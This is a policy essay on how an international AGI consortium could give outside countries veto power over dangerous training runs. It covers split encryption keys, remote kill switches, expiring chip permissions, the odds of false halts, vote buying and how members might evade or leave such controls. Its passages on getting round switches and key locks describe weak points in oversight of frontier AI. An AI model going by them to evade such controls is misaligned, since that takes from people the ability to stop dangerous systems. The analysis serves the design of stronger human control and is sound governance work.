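Engineers would probably divide up the encryption key, which is short, instead of the weights. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. To let any two people recover the key together, engineers choose a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and give each person a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single holder learns nothing about the key, but two points determine the line and reveal the key. To require six holders, engineers would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

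If the United States used its 52% of the votes to start a training run past the dangerous threshold, split weights could not prevent it, because a new model starts from random numbers and the chips need its weights unlocked throughout training. Once the model was finished and locked, four founders could refuse to unlock it for use or further training, but this would work only if nobody had kept an unlocked copy.

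The kill switches could stop the run if they worked, but the United States could disconnect the ones on its own soil. The other founders could then shut down only their half of the computing power. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as in the estimate behind MIRI's treaty, better algorithms would make up for losing half the chips in about seven and a half months. The switches would therefore only delay the United States if it were determined to continue.

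A more secure design would make the chips work only with a coded permission that expired after, say, a week. Cutting the cable would then stop the run instead of protecting it. Chipmakers would have to build this into the hardware, and a government holding the chips might eventually find a way around it.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would spread the power to stop dangerous work more widely. An international organisation would bring most of the world's advanced chips to a few monitored sites and develop AI there, and only these sites could do AI research above a set computing threshold. The proposal builds on the idea of "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might let one of them dominate the rest. It would give states three ways to stop dangerous work:

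- The organisation could cut off a state's access to its models, and in the worst cases to its chips.
- A large minority of participating states could switch the chips off remotely or impose a pause against the organisation's wishes. The suggested minority for the off switch is about 30%, though it might be higher.
- As a last resort, a state with the means could attack a data centre with conventional missiles. The sites would be far from cities to limit the harm.

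If all 193 UN members took part, 58 of them could stop a run at the threshold. That would give states that now have no say a very strong right. But only countries with suitable missiles could act alone, so France could threaten a data centre by itself while Bangladesh would need 57 allies. An attack could also start a war, which might be worse for outsiders than the run. The plan's author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

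Both kinds of control could be extended to outsiders. Holding a key or switch requires no access to the technology, which avoids the problem with Intelsat's membership, where a vote came with rights to inventions. The consortium should lock the model twice, with one key divided among founders and a second among outsiders, so that neither group could open it alone. If outsiders were simply added to the founders' pool of key holders, six founders could still unlock the model without them. A run's weekly permission could also require a code from each group.

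### How often would someone halt a run by mistake?

A switch that many people can use is more likely to be used wrongly. A holder might misread a test result, panic, act out of spite, or lose control of the switch to a hacker. If each of n holders has a probability q of causing an unjustified halt in a given year, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each switch holder had a 2% chance of triggering a false halt in a given year, nine founders with separate switches would have a 17% chance of at least one false halt that year. If all 193 UN members had switches, the chance would be 98%.

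Requiring several holders to act changes this a great deal. If a halt needs k holders, the chance that at least k of them wrongly want one in the same year is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}q^i(1-q)^{n-i}$$

| Holders needed for a halt | Chance of a false halt with 9 holders | With 193 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 98% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 74% |
| 5 | Less than 0.001% | 34% |
| 10 | Not possible | 0.6% |

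The number of holders needed to halt a run must be low enough that they can stop one that is dangerous. If each of nine founders had an even chance of acting in a real emergency, requiring three of them to act would stop the run 91% of the time, while requiring six would stop it only 25% of the time. A large group can both avoid needless halts and stop dangerous runs. With 193 holders and a minimum of ten, the group would halt the run in 99.5% of real emergencies even if each state had only a one in ten chance of acting.

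This encouraging result assumes that states decide independently, but they often act in blocs. Suppose the 193 states formed ten blocs of about 19, and everyone in a bloc followed its leader. A single bloc could then supply the minimum of ten states needed for a halt. The chance of a false halt would rise from 0.6% to 18%, and the chance of stopping a real danger would fall from 99.5% to 65%. Requiring two blocs would cut the chance of a false halt to 1.6%, but it would also cut the chance of a justified one to 26%. A convincing false alarm or a flaw in the switches' software could have a similar effect, because either could affect every holder at once. It would therefore be better to choose a modest number of key holders from different regions, and give them direct access to the inspectors, than to rely on the number of governments.

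False halts matter less if they are short. If a year's delay costs members $200 billion, a month's delay costs about $17 billion. Nine founders with separate switches would cause an average of 0.18 false halts a year, costing an expected $3 billion a year if each halt lasted a month. With 193 states, the expected cost would be about $64 billion a year. Letting one run go ahead at a 10% accident risk costs the world an expected $2.5 trillion, so even a switch that is fairly prone to false halts could be worth having. These estimates would change if halts had no time limit, a rival were close behind, or hospitals and power grids depended on the machines being shut off.

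### Hold-outs and blackmail

In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments paid deputies to do it. Under Augustus III, who reigned until 1763, no session after 1736 produced any laws. A rival of an AI consortium could likewise bribe one small state to hold up the consortium while the rival caught up.

A veto for every outside state would also make side payments very hard to agree on. At a 3% accident probability, members expect to gain $1.7 trillion and outsiders to lose $0.7 trillion, so members could compensate every outsider and still gain. But if each of the 184 states held out for $10 billion, the total would be $1.84 trillion, more than the members' expected gain, and the run would not happen. A state with a thousandth of the outsiders' stake expects to lose only $0.7 billion, yet it could demand far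 more, especially if it were the last to agree.

With a group veto, no single state can hold out like this, but members can buy a majority too cheaply. The 93 smallest of the 184 outside states are a majority but have less than a tenth of the outsiders' population. If losses are proportional to population, those 93 states expect to lose less than $0.35 trillion from a run at 10%. Members could compensate all of them out of their own $1 trillion gain, even though outsiders as a whole expect to lose $3.5 trillion. If the approving states also had to represent half of the outsiders' population, fair compensation would cost at least $1.75 trillion, more than members could pay from their gain.

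Time limits help against blackmail as well as mistakes. A holder who can stop a run permanently can demand almost as much as the run is worth to members. A three-day halt would cost members about $1.6 billion on the figures above, so they wouldn't pay much more than that to avoid one.

A clause that combined these ideas might read:

1. Chips used for a run past the dangerous threshold shall work only with a coded permission that expires after [seven] days.
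2. Each permission needs codes from [six] founders and from [eight] of the [fifteen] key holders whom the Outsiders' Body appoints. The Outsiders' Body shall appoint no more than [three] from any one region.
3. Any [three] key holders from different regions may halt a run for [72] hours if they publish their reasons. The run may then resume unless the Outsiders' Body votes to extend the halt.
4. A key holder may join only one such halt in each run, unless the inspectors report new evidence.

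If each of the fifteen key holders has the same 2% chance of error, there is a 0.3% chance that three or more will make a mistake in the same year. If each has an even chance of acting in a real emergency, there is a 99.6% chance that at least three will act.

Paragraph 2 is the actual veto and the provision members would be most tempted to escape. The controls work only on the chips that contain them, so a member expecting a refusal could build another data centre with ordinary chips and train there, either secretly or openly after leaving the consortium. Inspectors would need to track new chips from the factory onwards, because a secret data centre would be much harder to find once it was running.

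## Whether outsiders would vote against the risk

A veto protects people outside the consortium only if their governments are willing to use it. The calculations so far mostly assume that these governments would refuse a run if their people would lose more than they gained. But a government might approve such a run because it wants the benefits of a better model as soon as possible, shares its voters' optimism about AI, or has sold its vote.

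### What benefits do to the vote

Under Intelsat for AGI, countries in good standing would get a share of the profits through the reserved 10% of the equity, cheap access to some models, and the right to trade in AI products. Forethought wants these benefits mainly to discourage other countries from racing or stealing model weights, though it also considers them fairer. The benefits would give delegates a reason to favour scaling, since a more capable model should bring bigger profits and better services.

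In the worked example, outsiders gain $0.5 trillion from a run and would lose $40 trillion in an accident, so they accept an accident probability of up to 0.5/40, or about 1%. Suppose the run were more valuable, and outsiders got another $3 trillion from it. Their limit would rise to 3.5/40, or about 9%. (If they got the extra money only when the run succeeded, it would be about 8%.)

That could be a good outcome. If the $3 trillion is new wealth, the world's total gain rises from $2.5 trillion to $5.5 trillion, and the impartial limit rises from 5% to 11%. Outsiders would still be a little more cautious than an impartial judge, and would block the runs with risks between 9% and 20% that selfish members would start.

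Members could not pay $3 trillion out of the original run, because it brings them only $2 trillion. The table shows what happens if they share that gain, paying before the run starts:

| Members pay outsiders (trillion dollars) | Outsiders' limit | Members' limit | Highest risk both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | 20% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 3.75% | 10% | 3.75% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

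If members pay outsiders $1.5 trillion, both sides reject any run riskier than the impartial limit. A larger payment would not get a riskier run approved, because members would gain too little from the run. So if the money reaches the people at risk, and they vote based on everything they could lose, members cannot afford to buy approval for a run that is bad for the world.

This protection fails when governments count the money in full but not the losses. Ministers may expect to be out of office before an accident happens, and some rulers don't answer to voters at all. Suppose outside governments count only a quarter of their people's losses. A payment of $0.5 trillion would then raise their limit to 10%, and members would still want to go ahead. At that risk, the outside governments' people would face an expected loss of $3 trillion even after the payment.

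Whether a payment is fair compensation therefore depends on who receives it and who decides. A sum shared among everyone at risk, after an open debate about the odds, is very different from a loan to a government that approves the run in private. Fairness also depends on what happens to a country that refuses. In Intelsat for AGI, a country that lost its good standing would lose access to models and AI trade, as well as the members' promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. The draft does not list voting against a run as grounds for losing that standing, but the members would judge whether a country had kept it. A country that voted yes for fear of losing these benefits and protections would not have meaningfully accepted the danger.

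Poverty makes the question harder. Divided equally among 7.4 billion outsiders, $3 trillion is about $400 each, which is more than four months' income for someone living on $3 a day. Such a person might accept a risk that most Canadians would refuse. Some people would call the payment exploitation, but forbidding it would leave the person poorer, and just as exposed if members went ahead anyway. I think the payment is acceptable if people can refuse the run without losing what they already have, though money paid in advance wouldn't help anyone killed in an accident.

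People may also dislike being paid to accept a danger. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby, and about half said yes. When the economists also offered each resident thousands of dollars a year, only about a quarter said yes.

### What people outside the consortium think of AI

People in many emerging economies are more hopeful about AI than Americans are. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes research firm Public First's 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. On balance, Nigerians were the most likely to think AI would make society better, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* similarly reports that three-quarters of people in the Middle East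 and Africa trust AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe.

Answers to other survey questions are more mixed. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of Brazilians and a similar share of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. No more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited. Brazilians may well expect AI to improve society and still worry about it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that about as many people are excited about AI as are nervous about it, and that many are both.

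Opinion can also change quickly. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It was 52% again in June 2026, when only 9% were mainly excited. An accident or a wave of job losses might cause a similar jump in Nigeria or India.

These surveys give little evidence of how much catastrophic risk people would accept. Most are about AI in general, which for many people means chatbots and translation. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* has collected 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, but its main group on extinction or catastrophe contains only 13 of them, from ten countries. Some findings suggest that enthusiasm for everyday AI would not extend to a dangerous training run. Many people in the Public First survey feared that AI would take control, and the Ipsos survey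 in Policy Magazine found that confidence drops when people hear the words "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence".

For hope alone to justify a 10% chance of an accident in the worked example, outsiders would have to expect $4 trillion from the run, eight times the original figure. A survey would be more useful if it asked people whether they would approve a model that should raise incomes by 5% if scientists saw a 1% chance that it would kill millions, and then whether they would approve it if that chance were 5%. Pollsters would need to explain the odds carefully and reach people without internet access.

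The existing surveys are better evidence about the political pressure on delegates. The Nigerian or Indian government would probably face less anger at home for approving a training run than the Canadian government would, but Nigerian and Indian voters might be less comfortable with who was in charge. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a median of 37% of people across the 25 countries Pew surveyed trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU.

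### Aid for votes on the Security Council

Most evidence on whether powerful states pay for votes comes from the UN Security Council, where ten of the fifteen seats rotate among countries that serve two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared each developing country's American aid during its terms with its aid at other times between 1946 and 2001. American aid was 59% higher during a term. UN aid was 8% higher, but that difference could easily be chance.

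The 59% figure is imprecise, but the timing of the aid makes it more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how often the New York Times mentioned the Council. In quiet years, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest years they got almost 170% more, or about $45 million for a typical country. Countries campaign for seats years ahead and can't know whether a crisis will come during their term, so the kind of country that wins a seat is unlikely to explain this pattern. Aid also rose in the year of the election and fell almost to its old level after the term ended.

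More aid for members does not prove that anyone's vote changed. Kuziemko and Werker point out that nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and that sponsors usually know the result before they call a vote. Carter and Stone (2010) compare the problem to campaign donations in the US Congress, which may buy votes or may go to politicians who already agree with the donor. They also suggest that if aid has not corrupted UN voting, this may be because most of the votes matter too little for donors to pay for them. That reason would not apply to a vote on a training run worth trillions.

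Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, recorded how every member voted on 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. Temporary members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year got 42% more American aid, 51% more in IMF loans and 51% more in World Bank loans than they otherwise would have. Those that voted differently from it even once got no significant increase. For World Bank loans, though, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

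The United States tended to reward friendly countries with its own aid, and less friendly ones through the IMF and the World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice. Ecuador, for example, had a president critical of Washington when it served on the Council in 1991 and 1992, and it sided with the United States on 12 resolutions about Iraq. American aid to Ecuador fell, but World Bank lending rose from $45 million in 1989 to $173 million in 1991. If a charter required members to disclose only their own aid, payments like these could go unreported.

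Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland had earlier found, in *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009), that Council members got more World Bank projects but not larger loans. Their *Global horse trading* (2009) found that members were more likely to be in an IMF programme and faced fewer conditions when they were. A lender can therefore favour a government without lending it more, for example by easing the conditions on its loans.

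Pressure sometimes fails. Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the first Gulf War, and the United States cut its aid. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States reportedly promised Security Council members large rewards for their support, but several poor countries declined to commit themselves, and the resolution to authorise the war never came to a vote. The war was very unpopular and France had threatened a veto, so these countries had a reason to hold out and some political cover. Outsiders asked to approve a training run might have no such reason or cover.

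### Aid for votes on whaling

The International Whaling Commission is a cleaner test because its members have argued for decades over whether to allow commercial whaling. Japan is in favor, while the United States, Britain and France are opposed. Each member has one vote, and any country can join for a modest fee. Mali and Mongolia, which are landlocked, joined and voted with Japan.

*Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel, 2015) compares what each of the four donors gave a country before and after it joined Japan's side. Japanese aid rose by about $9 a head the year after the switch and was about $18 a head higher from the second year on. Aid had not been rising beforehand, so the increase looks like a reward. Small Caribbean islands account for much of the effect. For Saint Kitts and Nevis, with fewer than 50,000 people, $18 a head is less than $1 million a year.

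Aid from the other three donors fell by up to $19 per person, but the decline had begun about three years before countries switched. Those donors may have cut aid partly as punishment, or countries that were already losing Western aid may have turned to Japan. Dippel also reports that two earlier studies of Japanese aid and whaling votes fail standard statistical checks. Japan denies buying votes. According to ENN's *Japanese Aid to Smaller Nations Coincides with Whaling Votes*, Nicaragua and other new members said they voted on the science and the aid had nothing to do with it. The timing of the Japanese aid makes that hard to believe of the whole group, though it proves nothing about any one country.

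These prices are very low compared with what outsiders could lose in an AI accident. A bare majority of outside states is 93, and buying their votes at $45 million each, roughly doubled for inflation since the 1990s, would cost about $8 billion. Fully compensating the people of even the 93 smallest states could cost up to $350 billion for a run with a 10% accident probability. Governments would surely ask for more than they got for a resolution on Iraq, but even ten times as much could fall far short of full compensation.

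### Protecting the delegates

A charter should give every outside state its share of the gains when a run goes ahead, even if that state voted against it, so that no government earns more by voting yes. The consortium should pay this share by a fixed formula, preferably to people rather than treasuries, and only an independent court should be able to suspend the payments.

Paying outsiders a flat sum whether or not the run happens would remove the temptation to approve it. But their limit would stay at 1.25%, so they would block many good runs. A share of the gains is better if delegates take their people's losses seriously. Neither arrangement would stop a member from offering an outsider a separate trade deal or weapons. Members should have to publish any unusual change in aid, loans or trade terms for voting countries, including changes they arrange through international lenders.

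Secret ballots would make it harder for a buyer to check that it got the votes it paid for, but they would also hide a government's vote from its own people. Japan proposed secret ballots at every Whaling Commission meeting from 2001 to 2006. Dippel suggests that secrecy might have made votes cheaper, because whaling had little public support in most countries on Japan's side, and a secret vote would have spared their governments criticism at home. A buyer can also avoid having to check individual votes by promising every state a reward if the run is approved. Governments should therefore vote in public, while people who represent only themselves, such as members of a citizens' panel, should vote in secret.

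Fixed terms offer limited protection. Elected Security Council members serve fixed terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election, yet they got the extra aid, because a government remains in power after its seat has gone. A fixed term protects an individual delegate better, provided her government cannot recall her for voting no. But this protection also makes her harder for voters to control, and an AI company could offer her a well-paid job after her term. The charter could ban such jobs for five years.

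Small states would also need technical advisers, since few foreign ministries could judge a safety case for a frontier model. If a state has a thousandth of the outsiders' stake and its advisers raise the estimated chance of an accident from 4% to 12%, its expected net loss rises from $1.1 billion to $4.3 billion. An honest government would ask for much more money or refuse. A corrupt one might take the same bribe as before, so the advisers should publish their estimate for voters and journalists. The advisers should work for the outsiders' own body, with a budget that members cannot cut. Even so, many of the best-qualified people will have worked for AI companies or hope to.

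Regional delegates would let small states share those advisers and would make governments' votes more expensive to buy. Suppose fifteen delegates each represented about 490 million people, and a run needed eight of their votes. At a 10% accident probability, fair compensation for eight regions would be almost $1.9 trillion, well above the $1 trillion that members expect to gain. But bribing eight individuals would be much easier than bribing 93 governments. A large country might also dominate its region. India has more people than two such regions combined, so some delegates would represent only one country.

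Citizens' panels avoid some of these problems because nobody knows in advance who will serve. Organisers would choose people by lottery from across the outside states, give them time to question experts on both sides, and ask whether the run should go ahead. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery discussed climate change before the UN summit in Glasgow, so a worldwide panel is feasible. If 60% of outsiders would oppose a run after hearing the evidence, a truly random panel of 100 would have a majority against it about 97% of the time.

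The organisers would have a lot of influence, though, since they would choose the experts and write the summaries. Panel members could not see the most sensitive evidence, and those from authoritarian countries might fear punishment for a vote their government disliked. A panel would therefore work best alongside the delegates, with a run needing approval from both. A member that had bought the votes of most governments would still have to persuade the panel's hundred members that the run was worth the risk.

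## Why members would grant such rights and keep to them

Governments rarely give up power over a project they dominate, but the United States did so in Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1971. The agreement replaced the US majority with the 40% cap and moved management of the satellites from the US company Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979.

Forethought traces this to the original bargain, in which Europe accepted American control in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink before then. At the final conference in 1971, any change to an unsettled part of the text needed a two-thirds majority. The agreement grew out of a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia.

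The United States also still needed other governments' consent for ground stations, and it needed radio frequencies. An international body allocated these with one vote for each country, so poor countries with no satellites had a say over frequencies Intelsat could not operate without.

It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. The United States gave up fairly little by accepting the cap, because its share of the traffic was falling anyway. But the promise made in 1964 had value mainly because the United States would still need the other countries when it came time to keep it.

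Intelsat for AGI includes a similar promise, but it might not be due until five years after AGI, when the project could need very little from anyone. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing.

### What a consortium would need from outsiders

| Need | Outsiders who could withhold it | Once the project is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
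| Chips, equipment and materials | Taiwan (advanced chips), China (refined rare earths) | Fades as the project builds up stocks or its own factories |
| Energy and money | Gulf states | Fades once the data centres are built and powered |
| Talent | India, France and many others | Disappears if AI takes over the research |
| Markets | Almost every country | Lasts longer, though members may come to need exports less |
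| No rival project | China, or a group of mid-sized economies | Disappears once nobody could catch up |
| No theft of model weights | States with capable intelligence services | May grow, because the weights are worth more |

MacAskill's choice of founders takes much of this leverage away from outsiders. He includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they are essential to making chips, and his draft puts all the data centres on founders' territory. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, mainly to make it easier for China to join. Most other outsiders could withhold little besides workers and customers, and doing so would matter only if many of them acted together.

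A simple calculation shows how quickly a threat to withhold chips would lose its force. Suppose the consortium doubles its stock of chips every year, and its outside suppliers stop deliveries t years before a planned run. On the planned date it has only 1/2^t of the chips it wanted. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate behind MIRI's treaty, better algorithms make up the shortfall after a delay of

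$$d = t\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3} \approx 0.63\,t$$

years. The table uses the earlier assumption that a year's delay costs members $200 billion.

| Deliveries stop | Delay to the run | Cost to members | Highest accident risk members accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | None | 20% |
| 2 years before | 15 months | $252 billion | 17.5% |
| 1 year before | 7.6 months | $126 billion | 18.7% |
| 6 months before | 3.8 months | $63 billion | 19.4% |
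| 1 month before | 19 days | $11 billion | 19.9% |

Even an early embargo would not bring members close to the impartial limit of 5%, unless a rival were near enough to overtake them during a 15-month delay. A late embargo would have little effect. Outsiders would do better to threaten an embargo while members are still negotiating the charter, and to ask for a lasting right in exchange for the supplies.

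Leverage also depends on what the US government believes about AI. In Forethought's note on the project, MacAskill distinguishes a government that thinks AI will matter about as much as electricity from one that thinks an intelligence explosion is possible. The first would care mostly about sharing costs, while the second would make much larger concessions to get cooperation and would have to take other countries' threats more seriously, because those countries would fear losing all their power. The best time for outsiders to negotiate is therefore probably after governments have begun to take AGI seriously but before one project has a commanding lead. That period could be short, so outsiders should have their text ready before it starts.

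### How outsiders might use their leverage

MacAskill proposes asking the United States for little. He gives it 52% of the votes because he thinks the likely alternative is American domination without partners. In return for limited foreign influence, the United States would get foreign researchers, priority access to scarce chips, and help with the costs. He wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. He also argues that a modest request does not need very credible threats behind it.

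The coalition would use its leverage to win seats for its own members, not for the people left unprotected. The same happened in the 1960s. Within a month of passing its satellite law in 1962, the United States had decided to exclude the UN and developing countries from the talks, partly because it expected them to want one vote each.

The smaller founders have a selfish reason to bring outsiders in. Under the draft treaty, all eight of them together could not stop a training run that the United States wanted. If a chamber of outsiders had to consent to each dangerous run, the eight could lobby it when they had doubts about one.

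A second approach is to build a separate project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources. It argues that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese models, which the supplier can restrict or cut off, or fall behind. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, so a well-funded project might attract many of them. Its models would also give the partners leverage in later negotiations.

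The obvious objection is the shortage of computing power. According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s (a widely used AI chip), while the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. Five planned European "gigafactories" would add at least 500,000 chips by 2027, and each of the newer chips would count as more than one H100, but the United States is building too. The blueprint's forecast cost for the leading training run is $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the whole budget of the planned joint European laboratory would not cover either run.

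Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money than the leaders. If the partnership did the same, the American-led project would have more to lose by pausing and might take more risks to stay ahead. Most countries would also be outside both projects and would need a say in the scaling decisions of each. The blueprint is better at giving mid-sized economies bargaining power than at protecting everyone else.

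Others propose that outside states declare in advance when they would intervene. A group of governments might announce that if anyone started a training run above a certain threshold without their consent, they would close their markets to the developer's AI products, stop supplying materials and recall their researchers. At the extreme, as in the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a state might threaten the data centres themselves. States need nobody's permission to make such a declaration, and it applies pressure before the run starts.

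But people have to believe the threat. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, he did not strike. Syria agreed to give up its declared stockpile, so the threat achieved something, but Syria later used chemical weapons again. A training threshold would be harder to police than a ban on chemical weapons, because a secret training run leaves no victims until something goes wrong.

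Each government would also be tempted to keep trading while the others paid for the embargo. Laws that closed markets automatically would help, especially if a panel of inspectors, rather than a minister, decided whether the run had happened. Because an early declaration gives the consortium time to stockpile, outsiders should rely mainly on things it cannot store, such as customers.

### Ignoring a refusal, renaming the work or leaving

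Winning a right is only half the problem, because members may no longer need outsiders when the time comes to honour it.

A member could ignore a ruling. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting rebels there. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. If an AI charter sent disputes to the Council, they would be subject to the same veto.

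Renaming the work as national security is less conspicuous. In 2022, World Trade Organization panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium were a security measure. The United States replied that other countries had no business reviewing its security decisions, and kept the tariffs. MacAskill's draft doesn't exempt military training runs, but it doesn't rule out an exemption. The authorisation clause adapted from Intelsat's rules would rule one out, because it explicitly covers national-security runs.

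A member's last option is to leave, and the draft treaty sets no terms for doing so. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why such terms are needed. It lets a state withdraw on three months' notice and does not require it to return what it gained as a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. A country leaving an AI consortium could already have the chips, the staff and perhaps a copy of the weights, and might need only weeks to put them to use.

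### American seabed mining outside the treaty

Seabed mining is the clearest current example of a powerful state working around an international regime. The International Seabed Authority oversees this mining under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Authority's chamber vetoes date from 1994, when governments rewrote the original terms because rich countries objected to them.

The United States still never joined the Authority. Members have even arranged for Italy to give up its seat on the Authority's Council if the United States does join, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Members of an AI consortium could likewise drop outsiders' rights to bring in the United States and still fail to get it to join.

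In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would ask the US government for permission to mine the seabed. Two other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that an executive order in April told American agencies to make seabed mining easier, including in international waters. The agencies rely on a 1980 American law whose standing in international law is disputed.

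The Authority responded slowly. In July 2025 it began an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and in January 2026 it wrote to 21 of them, all of which denied any problem. The company's two subsidiaries then took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that one subsidiary wanted to stop the Authority from cancelling a contract that was up for renewal.

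On 18 July 2026 the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the companies' right to due process. At its July meeting, the Authority's Council extended that contract for five years. The company could therefore keep its exclusive rights under the regime while seeking American permits for many of the same areas (Mongabay, *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract*, 2026).

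The Council had a legal reason, since the subsidiary had met the criteria for renewal and the inquiry was unfinished. But although all members reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate this mining, they then could not agree even to ask the tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the Authority. Applications under the American law overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for its own mining arm, partly to help developing countries take part.

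By the end of September the American regulator had certified the company's exploration application, a step short of approval. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the public had not seen the documents that American law requires, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

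A founding state of an AI consortium would be in a weaker legal position than the United States is here, because it would have signed the treaty it was breaking. But a laboratory under contract to the consortium could easily copy the company's tactics by setting up an affiliate, getting a national licence and training the next model there, using what it had learned on the shared project. The charter should therefore bind parent companies and affiliates, and end the contract of any firm that applies for a licence outside the consortium.

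The Authority's slowness also gave the company an argument. The Authority has been working on rules for commercial mining since 2014 and will not resume negotiations until March 2027, so nobody can lawfully start. The 46 countries that want a moratorium or pause welcome the delay, but it also makes a national permit more attractive. Outsiders who hold a right over training runs would be wise to accept deadlines and explain any refusal, so that members can always gain from making a better safety case.

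### Making it expensive to leave

In the worked example, members acting together expect to gain $1 trillion from a run with a 10% accident risk. To deter them from going ahead after outsiders refuse, leaving the agreement must cost them more than $1 trillion.

The United States might be harder to deter than the consortium. Suppose it could do the same run alone and keep the whole $2 trillion. Americans are 45% of the founders' population, so they might bear about $4.5 trillion of the members' $10 trillion loss from an accident. At a 10% risk of an accident, leaving the consortium would be worth about $1.55 trillion to the United States. It would go ahead at any risk below 44%, compared with 20% for the selfish consortium, because it would ignore the other founders' losses as well as those of non-members.

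These figures are invented, and the United States might not manage alone. But they show that outsiders could end up worse off if a strong right led the largest member to leave. So the right has to be designed together with what a member would lose by leaving.

The most dependable penalties for a member that leaves are physical, such as losing its chips in other founders' countries and the weekly permissions for the chips it holds at home. The charter could require a year's notice, forbid the departing member from starting a dangerous run in that time, and make it return or seal any chips and weights it got through the project. These measures would not hold a determined government for ever, but they would give the other members time to react.

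Other states could also refuse to recognise what a country gains by breaking the rules. The Law of the Sea Convention forbids its members to recognise claims to minerals mined outside its rules, which could make buyers wary of metal from an American-licensed mine. An AI treaty could similarly oblige every signatory, including those outside the consortium, to refuse imports of products from a model trained in breach of it. A country that broke the treaty would then lose a large market, though this threat would deter it much less if the model promised military dominance.

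Domestic law may be the best protection against a government that doesn't care what foreigners think. The conservation groups could go to an American court because the 1980 act sets procedures the regulator must follow. If each founder wrote the charter's rules on notice and consent into its own law, its citizens and companies could ask a judge to stop an unauthorised run. A legislature could repeal that law, but it would have to do so publicly.

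### The Manchester Compact

Governments now have an occasion to negotiate some of this before any consortium exists. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
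- developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In a letter to Burnham, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

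The promises of openness and independent checks are the most useful parts for countries outside the G20. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help a government that has nobody able to judge a safety case. But none of the four aims gives anyone a say over a scaling decision, and the announcement sets out no role for states outside the group.

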